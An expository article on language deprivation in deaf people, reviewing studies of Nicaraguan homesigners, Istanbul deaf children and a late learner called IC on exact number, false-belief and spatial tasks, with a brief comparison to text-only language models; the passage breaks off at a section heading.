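# Which cognitive abilities need language: evidence from language deprivation and what it implies for text-trained AI

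## What language deprivation is and what it can test

Language deprivation means growing up without enough access to any language, spoken or signed, to acquire one at the usual age. It mostly affects deaf children who cannot hear the speech around them and whose families do not sign. Hearing children almost never experience it, because the people around them talk. Doctors and teachers study language deprivation because of the harm it does. Psychologists also study it to learn which human abilities depend on having a language.

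Much of the psychological work concerns three abilities: knowing exactly how many things are in a set, predicting what a person with a mistaken belief will do, and finding one's bearings in a room from its shape together with a landmark. More recently, the same question has come up about neural networks that learn only from written text. These are roughly the reverse case, since they have language but no senses or body.

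### How a deaf child can miss a first language

Deafness does not by itself deprive anyone of language. Sign languages are full natural languages, and children who see one from birth acquire it in the same stages as hearing children acquire speech, according to *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*. But few deaf children see one from birth. About 5–10% have deaf signing parents, according to Gagne and Coppola (2017) in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*. The rest have hearing parents who do not know a sign language, and few of those parents become fluent. *Considering parental hearing status as a social determinant of deaf population health* reports that under 8% of deaf children regularly take part in fluent, two-way signed conversation.

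The other deaf children have only partial access to speech. Hearing aids amplify sound and cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve directly, but the spoken language that children acquire with them varies widely, even among those who receive implants early. Lipreading is unreliable. In *An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents*, Humphries, Mathur and colleagues (2024) describe how professionals often advise parents to use speech alone and wait, bringing in a sign language only once the child has fallen seriously behind. Humphries and colleagues advocate early signing and blame the medical profession, but the sequence they describe explains how a child with attentive parents and modern equipment can reach school age with very little language. In a poor rural area, there may be no school for deaf children within reach and nobody nearby who signs.

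Timing matters because the ability to become fluent in a first language declines with age. *Education and health of children with hearing loss* places the critical period at roughly the first five years of life and argues that later signing cannot fully make up for what a child missed. Deprivation therefore varies in degree. In *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025) studied 153 American children aged three to seven. The late learners of spoken English first had access to it at age two on average, and the late learners of American Sign Language at three and a half. Some deaf adults in other countries have never had access to any language.

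### Why deafness is not the cause

Deaf children of signing parents help researchers separate the effects of language deprivation from those of deafness. They hear no better than other deaf children, but they have had a language since birth. If deafness caused a deficit on some test, they should show it too, and they generally do not. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (Martín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 97 studies of how deaf people reason about other minds, and found ten in which those with deaf signing caregivers scored about the same as hearing people of their age. Quam and colleagues draw the same inference about mathematics and designed their own study around it, comparing children by whether their language was spoken or signed, and separately by whether they had it from birth or later. An effect of timing that appears in both speech and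 sign is hard to attribute to hearing.

The comparison is weakened because native signers (people who sign from birth) differ from other deaf children in more than language. They tend to have fewer additional medical conditions and a lower risk of neurological trauma, according to *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals*. Their parents are also practised at holding a deaf child's attention by sight, and Martín and colleagues think that this early interaction matters alongside language. They also rated 49% of the studies in their review as at high risk of bias. Missing language explains the deficits much better than deafness alone, which explains them poorly, but the children who missed out on language also missed a good deal of conversation.

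### Homesigners, late learners and the Nicaraguan cohorts

A homesigner is a deaf person with no usable spoken or signed language who communicates by gestures developed at home. Many of the homesigners studied live in Nicaragua. Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2024) report in *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* that the homesigners they worked with do not meet one another, and that each has a separate gesture system, which hearing relatives only partly adopt. Gagne and Coppola describe homesigners as engaging readily with friends and strangers and showing none of the social difficulties found in autism. Mature homesign systems have some regular grammar, including a way of marking the subject of a sentence. Homesigners lack a conventional language that they share with other people, but when a homesigner passes a test, homesign itself may have helped.

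Late first-language learners are people whose first real access to any language came after infancy. Some researchers count only people first exposed to a sign language after the age of five to seven, while Quam and colleagues count anyone whose exposure began after birth. A hearing adult who learns to sign as a second language is not in this group, because they learned a first language on time.

Nicaraguan Sign Language arose among deaf pupils in Managua from the late 1970s. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other. Brentari and colleagues trace the change to one school, which opened in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils and had 251 by 1983. The teachers at first used only spoken Spanish, but the pupils signed among themselves outside class, and a language grew out of the gestures they had brought from home. Researchers group its signers into cohorts by year of entry. The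 first cohort arrived in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when there was no sign language to learn. The second arrived between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s and learned from teenagers of the first cohort. Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition* that both cohorts began signing at the same age, but the second learned a more complex form of the language. Comparing the cohorts can therefore test the effect of the language itself while holding the age of learning constant.

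NSL signers learned their language at school, so they differ from homesigners in schooling as well as language. The first-cohort signers in Gagne and Coppola's study averaged ten and a half years of schooling, and the homesigners half a year. Gagne and Coppola therefore also tested hearing Spanish speakers who had barely attended school, most of them farm workers. If these speakers pass a test that homesigners fail, lack of schooling can't fully explain the homesigners' failure.

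### False-belief tasks

A false-belief task tests whether someone can predict the actions of a person who believes something untrue. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) describes the standard versions. In a changed-location task, the experimenter acts out a story with two dolls. Sally puts an object in one place and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look. The right answer is the original place. The experimenter then asks two control questions, where the object really is and where it was at the beginning. A child who gets those wrong may have lost track of the story, in which case the experimenter can't tell from the answer about Sally whether the child understands false beliefs.

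In an unexpected-contents task, the experimenter shows a child a familiar sweets box, opens it to reveal pencils, closes it, and asks what another child who has not looked inside will think it holds. Typically developing children start to pass these tasks at about four or five.

To pass, a child has to keep two versions of events in mind and hold back the answer that matches reality. In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) stress the second demand, since a child could understand beliefs and still blurt out where the object really is. A person with little language may also not understand the question, so researchers have made versions that use fewer words. In one picture version, a boy who is fishing has hooked an old boot but thinks it is a fish, and the participant points to the picture that belongs in the boy's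 thought bubble.

Some experiments measure only where infants look. Infants in their second year seem to look longer when a character acts against a belief the character should hold, which would suggest that some grasp of false belief comes before much language. Other laboratories have often failed to reproduce these findings, so this evidence cannot settle the question.

### Number tasks

People can deal with quantity in at least two ways without counting. One is to keep track of a few individual things. *Core systems of number* (Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke, 2004) describes an experiment in which infants of 10 and 12 months watched someone drop crackers one at a time into two buckets and then crawled to one of them. They chose the larger amount with one against two and two against three, but chose at random with three against four and even with one against four. The limit was about three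 items in a bucket, regardless of the ratio between the two amounts.

The other is approximate number, a sense of roughly how many things there are. How well it distinguishes two sets depends on the ratio between their sizes. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, found that six-month-olds could tell 8 from 16 but not 8 from 12. Feigenson and colleagues add that infants of this age can tell 16 from 32 but not 16 from 24. Both 8 and 16 and 16 and 24 differ by eight items, but infants can tell only the first pair apart, in which one set is double the other.

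In a simple model that fits this pattern, the mind places a set of *n* things at the position log *n* on an internal line, with the same amount of blur at every point. The distance between two sets is then log *m* − log *n*, or log(*m*/*n*), which depends only on their ratio. In natural logarithms, 8 and 16 are 0.69 apart, and so are 16 and 32, so the two pairs are equally easy to tell apart. 16 and 24 are only 0.41 apart, so they are harder to tell apart. A rival model, which spaces the numbers evenly and lets the blur grow in proportion to the number, makes nearly the same predictions. Precision improves with age, and *No intrinsic gender differences in children's earliest numerical abilities* puts the adult limit at a ratio of about ten to nine.

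Neither system yields exact number, such as knowing that a set has precisely nine members. Adults can barely sense the difference between nine and ten items, and they can't sense the difference between nineteen and twenty. To test exact number without words, an experimenter can lay out some disks and ask the participant to put down the same number, or knock on the table several times and wait for the participant to knock as many times. With children who have started to count, researchers often use Give-a-Number, which asks the child to hand over a certain number of toys, such as six. Children who succeed with every number in their counting range have grasped the cardinal principle, the rule that the last word in a correct count says how many things are in the set. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* treats how children get from the two early systems to that rule as an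 open question.

### Reorientation tasks

In a reorientation task, the experimenter hides an object in a corner of a room, turns the participant around until they are disoriented, and then lets them search for it. *The Developmental Trajectories of Children's Reorientation to Global and Local Properties* (Buckley, Holden and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which used a rectangular space of 4 by 6.25 feet with three white walls and one blue one.

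A rectangle looks the same after half a turn. If the toy is in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, the diagonally opposite corner also fits that description. Guessing blindly finds the toy a quarter of the time, and going by the room's shape finds it half the time. Doing better requires using the blue wall. Young children in the small room did not use it, and searched the two matching corners equally often. Rats behave similarly. Human adults combine the two cues, as does a phrase like "left of the blue wall", so researchers suspected that adults use language to combine them.

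Whether children fail depends on the room, though. Young children did use the blue wall in a space of 8 by 12 feet, and practice with a coloured wall in a triangular space helped them do so in a small rectangular one. A poor score in one small room is weak evidence that someone cannot combine shape and landmark at all. Comparisons between groups tested in the same room are more informative.

### What an ability might need language for

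A person may need language to acquire an ability, or may need it each time they use the ability. For example, someone might learn what "nine" means only by counting aloud but later recognise nine things without words, or they might have to say the number words in their head every time.

Deprivation cannot separate these possibilities, because a person who has never had a language lacked it both while growing up and when tested. Researchers therefore also study adults who have a language, and keep it occupied for a few minutes by making them repeat irrelevant words during a task. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* explains the logic of this method, called verbal interference, with a study of colour. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers are better at telling apart shades that fall on either side of the boundary.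 Years of practice could have improved their perception of these colours, or they could be using the words during the task. If they are using the words, a verbal distraction should remove the advantage and an equally demanding non-verbal one should not, which is what the study found.

An ability may need only part of a language. Exact number may need only a list of counting words, which some full languages lack. For understanding false beliefs, de Villiers and de Villiers discuss several candidates, including words such as "think" and "know", conversation about people's minds, and sentences such as "Miriam said that she baked the bread". That sentence can be true even if Miriam baked nothing, because the clause after "that" only reports what she said. They argue that such sentences give a child the means to represent a false belief. But children might understand false beliefs first and learn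 the sentences afterwards. A homesigner's failure on a false-belief task doesn't show which view is right, because the homesigner has missed the words, the conversation and the grammar.

### Necessary for people, sufficient for machines

Studying people deprived of language can test whether a human ability requires language. If a person without a language can clearly do something, language is not necessary for it. A failure is weaker evidence that language is necessary, because people deprived of language also miss much else.

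Training a network on text alone tests whether text is sufficient for a machine to learn an ability. A genuine success shows that text was enough for that network, but a failure may only mean that the network was too small or was trained on too little text. These studies and studies of language deprivation can't replace each other. Language could be necessary for people to learn exact numbers without being sufficient, since children who learn to count also have fingers, eyes and the two early number systems.

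A text-only model is a neural network trained to predict written text, with no images, sound or action in its training. The training program gives the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The program doesn't separately teach the network what a belief or a number is, so the network learns anything it does about them because that helps it predict words.

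The leading models of 2026 learn from more than text. Most begin with next-word prediction, but they also learn from images, people's judgments of their answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for completing a task. If one of them passes a false-belief task, any of these could have contributed. Models trained purely to predict text give clearer evidence, though many are older and much weaker.

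## Homesigners: people who grew up without a shared language

Adult homesigners see and handle things, work, and live among people who talk, so testing them shows how much a person can learn from this experience without a conventional language. Very few homesigners have taken part in experiments, and the most detailed results come from four adults in Nicaragua and sixteen children in Istanbul.

### What homesigners do well

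*Number without a language model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2011) describes three men and a woman in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29, who did not know one another. None had attended school regularly or learned Spanish or Nicaraguan Sign Language (NSL). They held jobs, earned money and spent time with hearing friends and relatives. They did as well as their hearing siblings and friends on tests of mental rotation, which require picturing an object after it has turned.

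They also handled money competently. All four could identify coins and notes, for example by gesturing a five and two zeroes for a 500-unit note, and could show which of two was worth more. Some questions mixed coins with notes, such as whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more or less than a 100-unit note. Three of the four did better than chance on every money task. The same people had trouble with number, but a person can learn that a 20 buys more than a 10 without counting, because each note has its own look and a fixed place in the order of value.

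Homesigners' gestures have considerable grammar. In *Communicating about quantity without a language model*, Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) list features that earlier research had found in homesign, including nouns, verbs, adjectives, and ways to negate a sentence or turn it into a question. They then filmed the same four adults describing short cartoons and found that the grammar also marked number. A homesigner could hold up fingers to show a particular number of things, or alter a gesture such as "grow" to show that more than one flower grew, without indicating how many. English does something similar with the plural *-s*.

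The homesigners had probably not copied this from the people around them. Each had a hearing partner who had communicated with them for at least twelve years, but the partners' gestures showed only some of the same patterns. Coppola and colleagues also studied a seven-year-old homesigner. His gestures had all the properties they had found in the adults' gestures, but his mother's did not.

Homesign may also be organised at a lower level, that of the handshapes themselves. In *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025) examined whether deaf children use handshapes that differ from one another in form, regardless of meaning, much as speech sounds do. They conclude that children can create such a system without an adult model. *Homesign Research, Gesture Studies, and Sign Language Linguistics* goes further and places homesigns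 closer to the sign languages of deaf communities than to the gestures hearing people make while talking.

If that is right, describing homesigners as people with no language is misleading. Goico and Horton (2023), in *Homesign*, object to that phrase and to calling homesigners "isolated", because researchers have often used such words without spending much time observing how these people live. They add that hearing researchers, including themselves, do most of this work. The objection affects what the experiments can show, because a homesigner may fail a test for lack of either the ready-made words of a conventional language or the community that uses it. Nobody has tested an adult with no communication system at all.

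### Exact number

In the first experiment on number, each homesigner watched ten short cartoons in which the number of things mattered to the plot, then retold them to a relative or friend who had not seen them. All four held up fingers to show how many things there were. They held up more fingers for more things, but the number was often wrong. One of them held up nine fingers for ten sheep in a pen.

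A storyteller may not care about the difference between nine sheep and ten, so the experimenter also asked the homesigners directly how many items were on cards showing between one and 30. They could take as long as they liked to answer. If an answer was wrong, she indicated this and asked again, often pointing to the items one by one or covering some of them to make clear that she wanted the exact number. The score included only first answers to cards with up to 20 items.

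The homesigners were right every time on cards with one to four items. Their wrong answers on larger sets were usually close. Spaepen and colleagues reported 44% accuracy for sets of four or more, so accuracy on sets of five or more was below 44%.

When the experimenter showed the cards for only a second or two, so that nobody could count, the homesigners' score on the larger sets fell to 31%. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school scored 34% under the same conditions. Two deaf users of American Sign Language (ASL) scored 50%, mainly because one was unusually good at estimating. The homesigners' approximate number sense therefore seems to work about as well as that of the hearing adults. When there was time to count, both comparison groups did well on the larger sets, but the homesigners improved much less.

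Two findings suggest that the homesigners understood that the tasks called for exact answers, not estimates. Spaepen and colleagues had the same experimenter, who knows no sign language, explain the tasks to the ASL signers with the same gestures she used with the homesigners, and the signers understood. The homesigners' answers also changed when they had more time. When the cards appeared briefly, they did unusually well on 15 and 20 because they were rounding to whole hands. With unlimited time, they did no better on 15 and 20 than on 14, 16 or 19, so they had apparently stopped rounding and were trying to be exact.

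The box task tested whether the homesigners understood that a set has an exact size. The experimenter put three to twenty objects in an opaque box and held up fingers to show how many there were. She then did one of five things: she took one object out, put that object back, doubled the number of objects, stirred them, or left them alone. The homesigner had to show how many were now in the box.

The homesigners repeated the original gesture on 97% of trials in which the number had not changed, and on none in which it had. When the number had changed, they adjusted the gesture in the right direction 92.5% of the time, showing fewer fingers after the experimenter took something out and more after she added something.

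The homesigners knew that removing a single object from the box changes how many there are, that stirring the objects does not, and that putting the object back restores the original number. This is good evidence that they understand exact size. The approximate number sense is too coarse to register one object taken from a large set, and they could not see into the box anyway, so they had to reason from what the experimenter did. But they lacked a reliable way to work out a new number when the set was large.

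**Matching.** Perhaps the homesigners could find the exact number but had trouble expressing it with their fingers. Six matching tasks avoided this problem by having them reproduce a number of poker chips or of knocks on the fist, sometimes answering chips with knocks or knocks with chips. In some tasks the experimenter's chips stayed in view, and in others she covered them as soon as the homesigner began.

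On sets larger than three, the homesigners were right 33% of the time across the six tasks. The unschooled hearing group scored 91% and the ASL signers 94%, and both groups counted. The homesigners' answers still centred on the right number. They did best when the chips stayed in view, when they got 61% of the larger sets right and missed by only one or two on the rest.

The homesigners got to 61% by matching their fingers to the experimenter's chips and then using the fingers to decide how many chips to put down. They didn't use the easier method of putting one chip next to each of the experimenter's, which gives the right answer without any idea of number. When they had to match a series of knocks, where keeping track on fingers would have helped most, none of them used their fingers. Two of the more capable homesigners still didn't when the experimenter tried toe taps in place of knocks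 to leave their hands free. The homesigners used their fingers to match objects they could see, but apparently had not realised that pairing things one to one guarantees that two sets are equal.

The homesigners scored 93% on matching one, two or three things, while both comparison groups scored 100%. Quam and colleagues point out that the homesigners found even these small sets harder when the objects were out of sight or when they had to match knocks instead of objects. Children who learned language late had similar trouble in Quam and colleagues' own study. So the ability to keep track of a few things, which infants already have, may suffer somewhat without early language.

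**Memory for number gestures.** All their lives, the homesigners had seen hearing people hold up fingers for numbers, and they had adopted the gestures. A memory experiment suggests why the gestures did not help more. For most people, remembering "eight" is no harder than remembering "three", because each is one word for a whole set. *Generating a Lexicon Without a Language Model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2013) tested whether homesigners' number gestures work the same way. Four homesigners watched videos of two, three or four gestures in a row and repeated them. Some videos showed number gestures and others showed gestures such as "child" and "come". Five signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language and nine unschooled Spanish speakers did equivalent tests in their own languages.

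The three groups remembered the ordinary gestures or words about equally well. The homesigners remembered numbers less well than both other groups, and in sequences of three gestures they got worse as the numbers grew, from 2 and 3 to 4 and 5 to 8 and 9. The size of the numbers made little difference to the other groups. The homesigners had no such trouble with two-handed gestures for ordinary things, so their difficulty with 8 and 9 probably didn't come from needing two hands to make those numbers. In about a third of the trials with 8 and 9, the homesigners produced a 6, 7 or 10 that had not appeared anywhere in the test.

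Spaepen and colleagues conclude that, for a homesigner, eight raised fingers are closer to "a handful, and one, and one, and one" than to a single word for eight. This helps explain the earlier results. The homesigners can represent each item, but they have no stable symbol for the total, like the last word of a count. To carry a number over from one set to another, they have only a row of fingers, which is easy to get slightly wrong. But the gestures for 8 and 9 also look alike, which may have made the largest numbers particularly hard.

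These findings do not show that exact number needs a whole language, or even a list of counting words. Spaepen and colleagues mention tally marks, written numerals and the abacus as other possible routes. But living among people who count does not seem to be enough. The homesigners live in a country where exact numbers matter every day, yet their difficulties resemble those of the Pirahã and Mundurukú in Brazil, whose languages have no words for large exact numbers.

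### False beliefs

Gagne and Coppola gave four adult homesigners a series of tests on understanding other people's points of view. They compared the homesigners with six first-cohort NSL signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers who had almost no schooling.

The first task tested whether participants understood what another person can see. The experimenter placed two pictures back to back, with a cat facing the participant, for instance, and a cap facing herself, and asked what each of them saw. Everyone answered correctly. A harder task tested whether participants understood how an object looks from the other side of a table. They looked at a toy truck on a turntable and chose the photograph that matched the experimenter's view. The homesigners did about as well as the other groups. One homesigner and one Spanish speaker struggled and tended to choose their own view.

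The next test was the false-photograph task. The experimenter put a toy duck on a chair, took an instant photograph, and laid the print face down before it developed. She then replaced the duck with a truck and asked what the photograph would show. Everyone who took the test, including all the homesigners, knew it would show the duck. To answer, they had to ignore what was now on the chair and report what had been there earlier. A false-belief task requires something similar, and hearing children typically pass the two at around the same age. If the homesigners had failed the false-belief task only because they could not ignore what was in front of them, they should have failed the photograph task as well.

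The false-belief tests used as little language as possible. Participants first fell for a trick themselves, then predicted whether someone else would fall for it.

In the cookie test, the experimenter set out three plates with one, two and four cookies and asked which was best. With the homesigners, she asked by pointing to the plates and giving a thumbs-up and thumbs-down with a questioning look. Everyone chose the plate with four. She then invited them to try one of its cookies, and they found that all four were ceramic fakes. When she asked again, everyone chose the plate with two.

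Then another member of the research team, who had been out of sight, came in, and the experimenter stressed that this person had not seen the game. The participant marked a picture to predict which plate the newcomer would choose. The correct prediction was the plate with four, because the newcomer could not know that the cookies were fake. Participants earned five córdobas for each correct prediction, and the total they could earn was worthwhile by local standards.

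The matchbox test worked the same way. Participants matched tools to objects: a pen to some paper, a pitcher of water to a glass, and a matchbox to a candle. When they opened the matchbox to light the candle, they found a key inside. From then on they matched the matchbox to a padlock. The newcomer, who had not seen inside, should still match it to the candle.

None of the homesigners passed either test.

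| Group | Shared language | Average schooling | Passed cookies | Passed matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | None | 0.5 years | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort NSL signers | An emerging sign language, from age 2–5 | 10.5 years | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | Spanish, from birth | 0.4 years | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners who got it wrong always gave the answer that they themselves knew to be correct, either the two real cookies or the padlock. Nobody predicted that the newcomer would choose the plate with a single cookie, or would match the matchbox to the paper, so the mistakes were not random. Forgetting can't explain them, because anyone who had forgotten the trick would have gone by appearances and got the right answer. The homesigners also clearly followed the game. In practice rounds with stickers, they understood that another person might have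 different tastes. Once the newcomer had discovered the trick, they correctly predicted the newcomer's next choice.

Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the homesigners assumed the newcomer already knew about the fake cookies. Hearing people constantly know things that a deaf person hasn't seen them find out, because somebody told them. Gagne and Coppola note that this may lead deaf people to credit hearing experimenters with more knowledge than they have. A homesigner who made this assumption would predict the plate with two, even if they understood false beliefs perfectly well. The second test provides some evidence against this explanation. By then the homesigners had watched the newcomer fall for the first trick and had lost money by not expecting it, yet they still predicted wrongly. But the second trick used different objects, and one surprise may not be enough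 to change an assumption they had held all their lives.

A bigger problem is that half of the hearing Spanish speakers failed the cookie test and five of the eight failed the matchbox test, although they had had a full language since birth. Gagne and Coppola suggest that these speakers mostly deal with family and others they know well, who fill in the gaps for them, so they get little practice at working out what a stranger thinks. The tests may also be harder than they look. An adult can have a full language and still fail, so failing is weak evidence that someone lacks the concept of a false belief. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* (Begby 2023) reconsiders the evidence from false-belief tasks in such people more generally.

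The groups are also so small that the homesigners' result, none out of four on each test, could easily be partly luck. Of the twelve homesigners and Spanish speakers, four passed the cookie test. If passing had nothing to do with which group a person belonged to, there would still be about a 14% chance that all four homesigners were among the eight who failed (70 of the 495 ways of picking four people from twelve). For the matchbox test, which only three of the twelve passed, the chance is about 25%.

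A larger study found a similar contrast between photographs and beliefs, but a less consistent link to language. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (*False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, 2018) tested 35 deaf people aged 6 to 22 in an isolated Peruvian city, with zero to 16 years of language experience. Thirty-four passed the false-photograph task, and the other had not understood it. Only seven passed the appearance test (the cookies type), and eleven passed the unexpected-contents test (the matchbox type). Participants who were older and had more language experience were more likely to pass the appearance test, but language experience did not predict who passed the unexpected-contents test.

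People can probably learn to work out what others see, and what a photograph will show, without a shared language. They may also be able to learn to predict what a mistaken person will do, but this is less certain. None of these tests measured whether homesigners look towards the place where a mistaken person would search before the person searches there. Such looks might reveal an understanding that homesigners don't show when they have to choose an answer.

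### Positions in space

Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, found that deaf children in Istanbul hardly ever used gestures to show where one object was relative to another, although gesture seems well suited to this. For example, a person can show that a box is on top of a bus by putting one hand on top of the other.

The children could not hear enough to learn Turkish, and their parents had not exposed them to Turkish Sign Language. In the first study, five of them, with an average age of four years and eight months, watched short videos, such as one of a toolbox moving onto the top of a school bus, and described what had happened. Ten hearing children, nearly a year younger on average, described the same videos in Turkish. The deaf children conveyed movement to or from a place in 65% of their sentences, and the hearing children in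 59%. But the deaf children conveyed where one thing ended up in relation to another in only 3% of their sentences (two in all), compared with 28% for the hearing children.

The design may have exaggerated the difference. The experimenter gave the children pictures of the objects in the videos as a memory aid, and the deaf children pointed at the pictures instead of making a gesture for each object and placing it in space. But Gentner and colleagues mention that six American homesigners in an earlier study also pointed to both objects without showing how they were arranged. Even children who see a sign language from birth learn its ways of describing positions fairly late, so a way to describe positions may be hard to invent.

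The second study tested whether the lack of such gestures goes with weaker spatial thinking. It involved 13 deaf children, two of whom had also been in the first study, and 13 hearing children. Each child saw two identical boxes, each with three shelves and a card on every shelf. One card in each box, the "winner", had a star on its back. The experimenter showed the child where the winner was in one box. The winner in the other box was always on the corresponding shelf, and the child had to point to it. The experimenter did not use words such as "top" or "middle" with the hearing children.

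The hearing children chose correctly on 64% of trials and the deaf children on 42%, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The difference was clearest when all the cards in a box looked alike: the hearing children scored 74% and the deaf children 45%. When the cards had different patterns, so that the matching picture was on the wrong shelf, the task was hard for everyone, but four hearing children still scored above chance and no deaf child did.

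The deaf children also had more trouble remembering the first location. When asked to point again to the winner in the first box, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 87% for the hearing children. Poorer memory explains only part of the gap in finding the second winner. On trials where the children remembered the first location correctly, the deaf children found the second winner 46% of the time, compared with 67% for the hearing children.

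To make the comparison fairer, Gentner and colleagues gave the deaf children 10 to 15 minutes of practice with the task's gestures and the hearing children two or three minutes. Occasional easy trials, in which the winner was outside the box, confirmed that both groups understood the rule. The researchers also tested 23 hearing children and kept the 13 whose scores were closest to the deaf children's on another spatial test, which involved picturing the shape two pieces would make when joined. The two groups averaged 12.3 and 12.1 out of 32 on that test.

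That match is weaker than it seems. Each question in the joining test had four options, so a child who guessed every answer would score about 8, and neither group scored far above that. The deaf children were also eight months older on average, which should have helped them in the shelf task but could mean that they were a little behind for their age in ways the match would not show.

The case that spatial words are responsible rests partly on earlier experiments with hearing children. Loewenstein and Gentner had found that American preschoolers did much better at the same shelf task if the experimenter said "I'm putting it at the top" instead of "I'm putting it here". The advantage remained a few days later, when nobody named the shelves. Naming a position seems to help a child notice it and remember it in a form that applies to another box, so children without such words could plausibly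 do worse. But Gentner and colleagues did not check most of the 13 deaf children for spatial gestures, and they acknowledge that the children had missed many other chances to learn that come with having a language.

### Schooling, and other things homesigners miss

Homesigners usually lack schooling as well as a shared language, and schools teach many of the skills that psychologists test. Some experiments account for the lack of schooling better than others.

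Lack of schooling probably does not explain the homesigners' difficulty with exact number. The unschooled Spanish speakers could count, and they got 91% of the larger sets right in the matching tasks. A child can learn to count at home or at the market, provided they can hear the words. The ASL signers got 94% right, so being deaf or communicating with the hands does not prevent exact counting. Knowledge of written numerals may still play some part. The homesigners generally knew the numerals up to 5 and had only patchy knowledge beyond that. Nobody tested the hearing group's knowledge of numerals, but Spaepen and colleagues think they probably knew them well.

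The comparison groups don't separate the effects of language and schooling on understanding false beliefs. The Spanish speakers had a language but no schooling, and about half of them failed the test. The first-cohort signers had been to school, but their language was still taking shape, and they did no better. So neither language nor schooling guarantees success, and the homesigners had neither. Testing deaf signers who had never been to school would help separate the two effects, but such people are almost impossible to find in Nicaragua.

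All the children in the Istanbul shelf task came from middle-class families, and most were too young to have had much school, so schooling probably matters less there. The main worry is how much conversation, explanation and play the deaf children had missed, because no comparison group of hearing children would have missed as much.

The samples are small throughout this research. The studies of number, memory and false belief each tested three men and one woman in Nicaragua, and the ages reported are consistent with these being the same four people. If so, the studies show that several difficulties occur together in these four adults, but they are not three independent samples. Larger samples are hard to find. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Self-Taught Vocabulary of Homesigning Deaf Children Supports Universal Constraints on Language*, one research team took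 several decades to collect data from ten homesigning children in five places.

Four homesigners are enough to show that an ability can develop without a conventional language, but it is harder to generalise from their failures. Their failure with exact numbers is the most convincing, because it appeared in several different tasks and unschooled speakers did not share it.

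## Case histories of people who met a first language late

A few people grow up with little or no language and start learning one in adolescence or adulthood. The most thoroughly tested of them is a deaf boy whom researchers call IC. When he was 13, Hyde, Winkler-Rhoades and colleagues gave him number and spatial tests in three sessions over nine weeks (*Spatial and numerical abilities without a complete natural language*, 2011). He was much better with exact numbers than the adult homesigners in Nicaragua, but he failed one kind of spatial task.

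### IC's early life

IC grew up mostly in a small African country. As a young baby he turned towards his mother's voice, but he stopped responding to voices after a fever at about six months. At two he had another illness, reportedly meningitis, and spent three months in hospital. By three he could run and jump, but he still babbled and produced no words.

At five he started at an ordinary school, which taught him no sign language and often left him by himself. He stopped going after a year and spent most of the next few years at home with his grandmother, or playing with his younger half-brother and friends. From age ten he had an hour of Portuguese Sign Language lessons a day. At 13 he moved to the United States, where he entered a residential school for deaf children between the first and second test sessions.

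At the first session he used very few conventional signs. He communicated with his family in gestures they had developed at home, and his half-brother was the only other person fluent in them. He was therefore close to being a homesigner, except that he had already had three years of sign lessons. He was sociable and found his way around the city without difficulty.

The half-brother and an assistant fluent in ASL helped explain the tasks. Five hearing children aged 12 to 14 took most of the same tests, though only four of them took certain tests.

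| Test | IC | Hearing children |
|---|---|---|
| Showing how many things are in a picture (up to 12) | 90% | 100% |
| Putting down the same number of stones | 100% | 100% |
| Choosing the larger of two numerals (harder pairs) | 97% | 99% |
| Addition, rough answer enough | 79% | 98% |
| Addition, exact answer needed | 46% | 85% |
| Finding a sweet among four identical boxes | 88% | 40% |
| Finding a sweet in the one odd-looking box | 100% | 100% |
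| Finding a sweet in a plain box, with the odd box present | 12% | 98% |
| Using a map to find a plain bucket | 79% | 91% |

### What IC could do with numbers

In the first session IC looked at pictures of houses, dogs or motorcycles and, without hesitation, held up fingers to show how many there were. For numbers from six to nine he held up all the fingers of one hand and the rest on the other, and for 12 he showed both hands and then two more fingers. He made three mistakes in 30 trials, all on sets of eight or ten, and was never off by more than two.

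By the second session he had switched to ASL number signs, some of which do not show the number as raised fingers. The experimenters sometimes saw him counting, touching his thumb to each finger in turn as he looked over the picture. He also gave the right sign for every written numeral they showed him, including 341 and 1000.

When he matched stones, he did not line his up with the experimenter's, so he was probably not just pairing them off. In another version, the experimenter tapped him on the shoulder and he had to tap back the same number of times. He was right on all 21 trials, but he had noticed that he could read the answers off the experimenter's score sheet. The score therefore can't be used to measure matching, although his reading of the sheet shows that he knew what the numerals meant.

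His arithmetic was weaker. The experimenters showed him a written sum beside a number and asked which was larger. Some problems needed only a rough estimate, such as 1 + 1 against 6, while others needed an exact answer, such as 3 + 2 against 6. On the exact problems he did no better than guessing overall, with 8 of 12 right for single digits and 3 of 12 for two-digit numbers. Hyde and colleagues attribute this to his not having learned the arithmetic facts that children learn in school. That is plausible, but it means his skill with exact numbers was mostly limited to counting and comparing.

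### Why IC did better than the Nicaraguan homesigners

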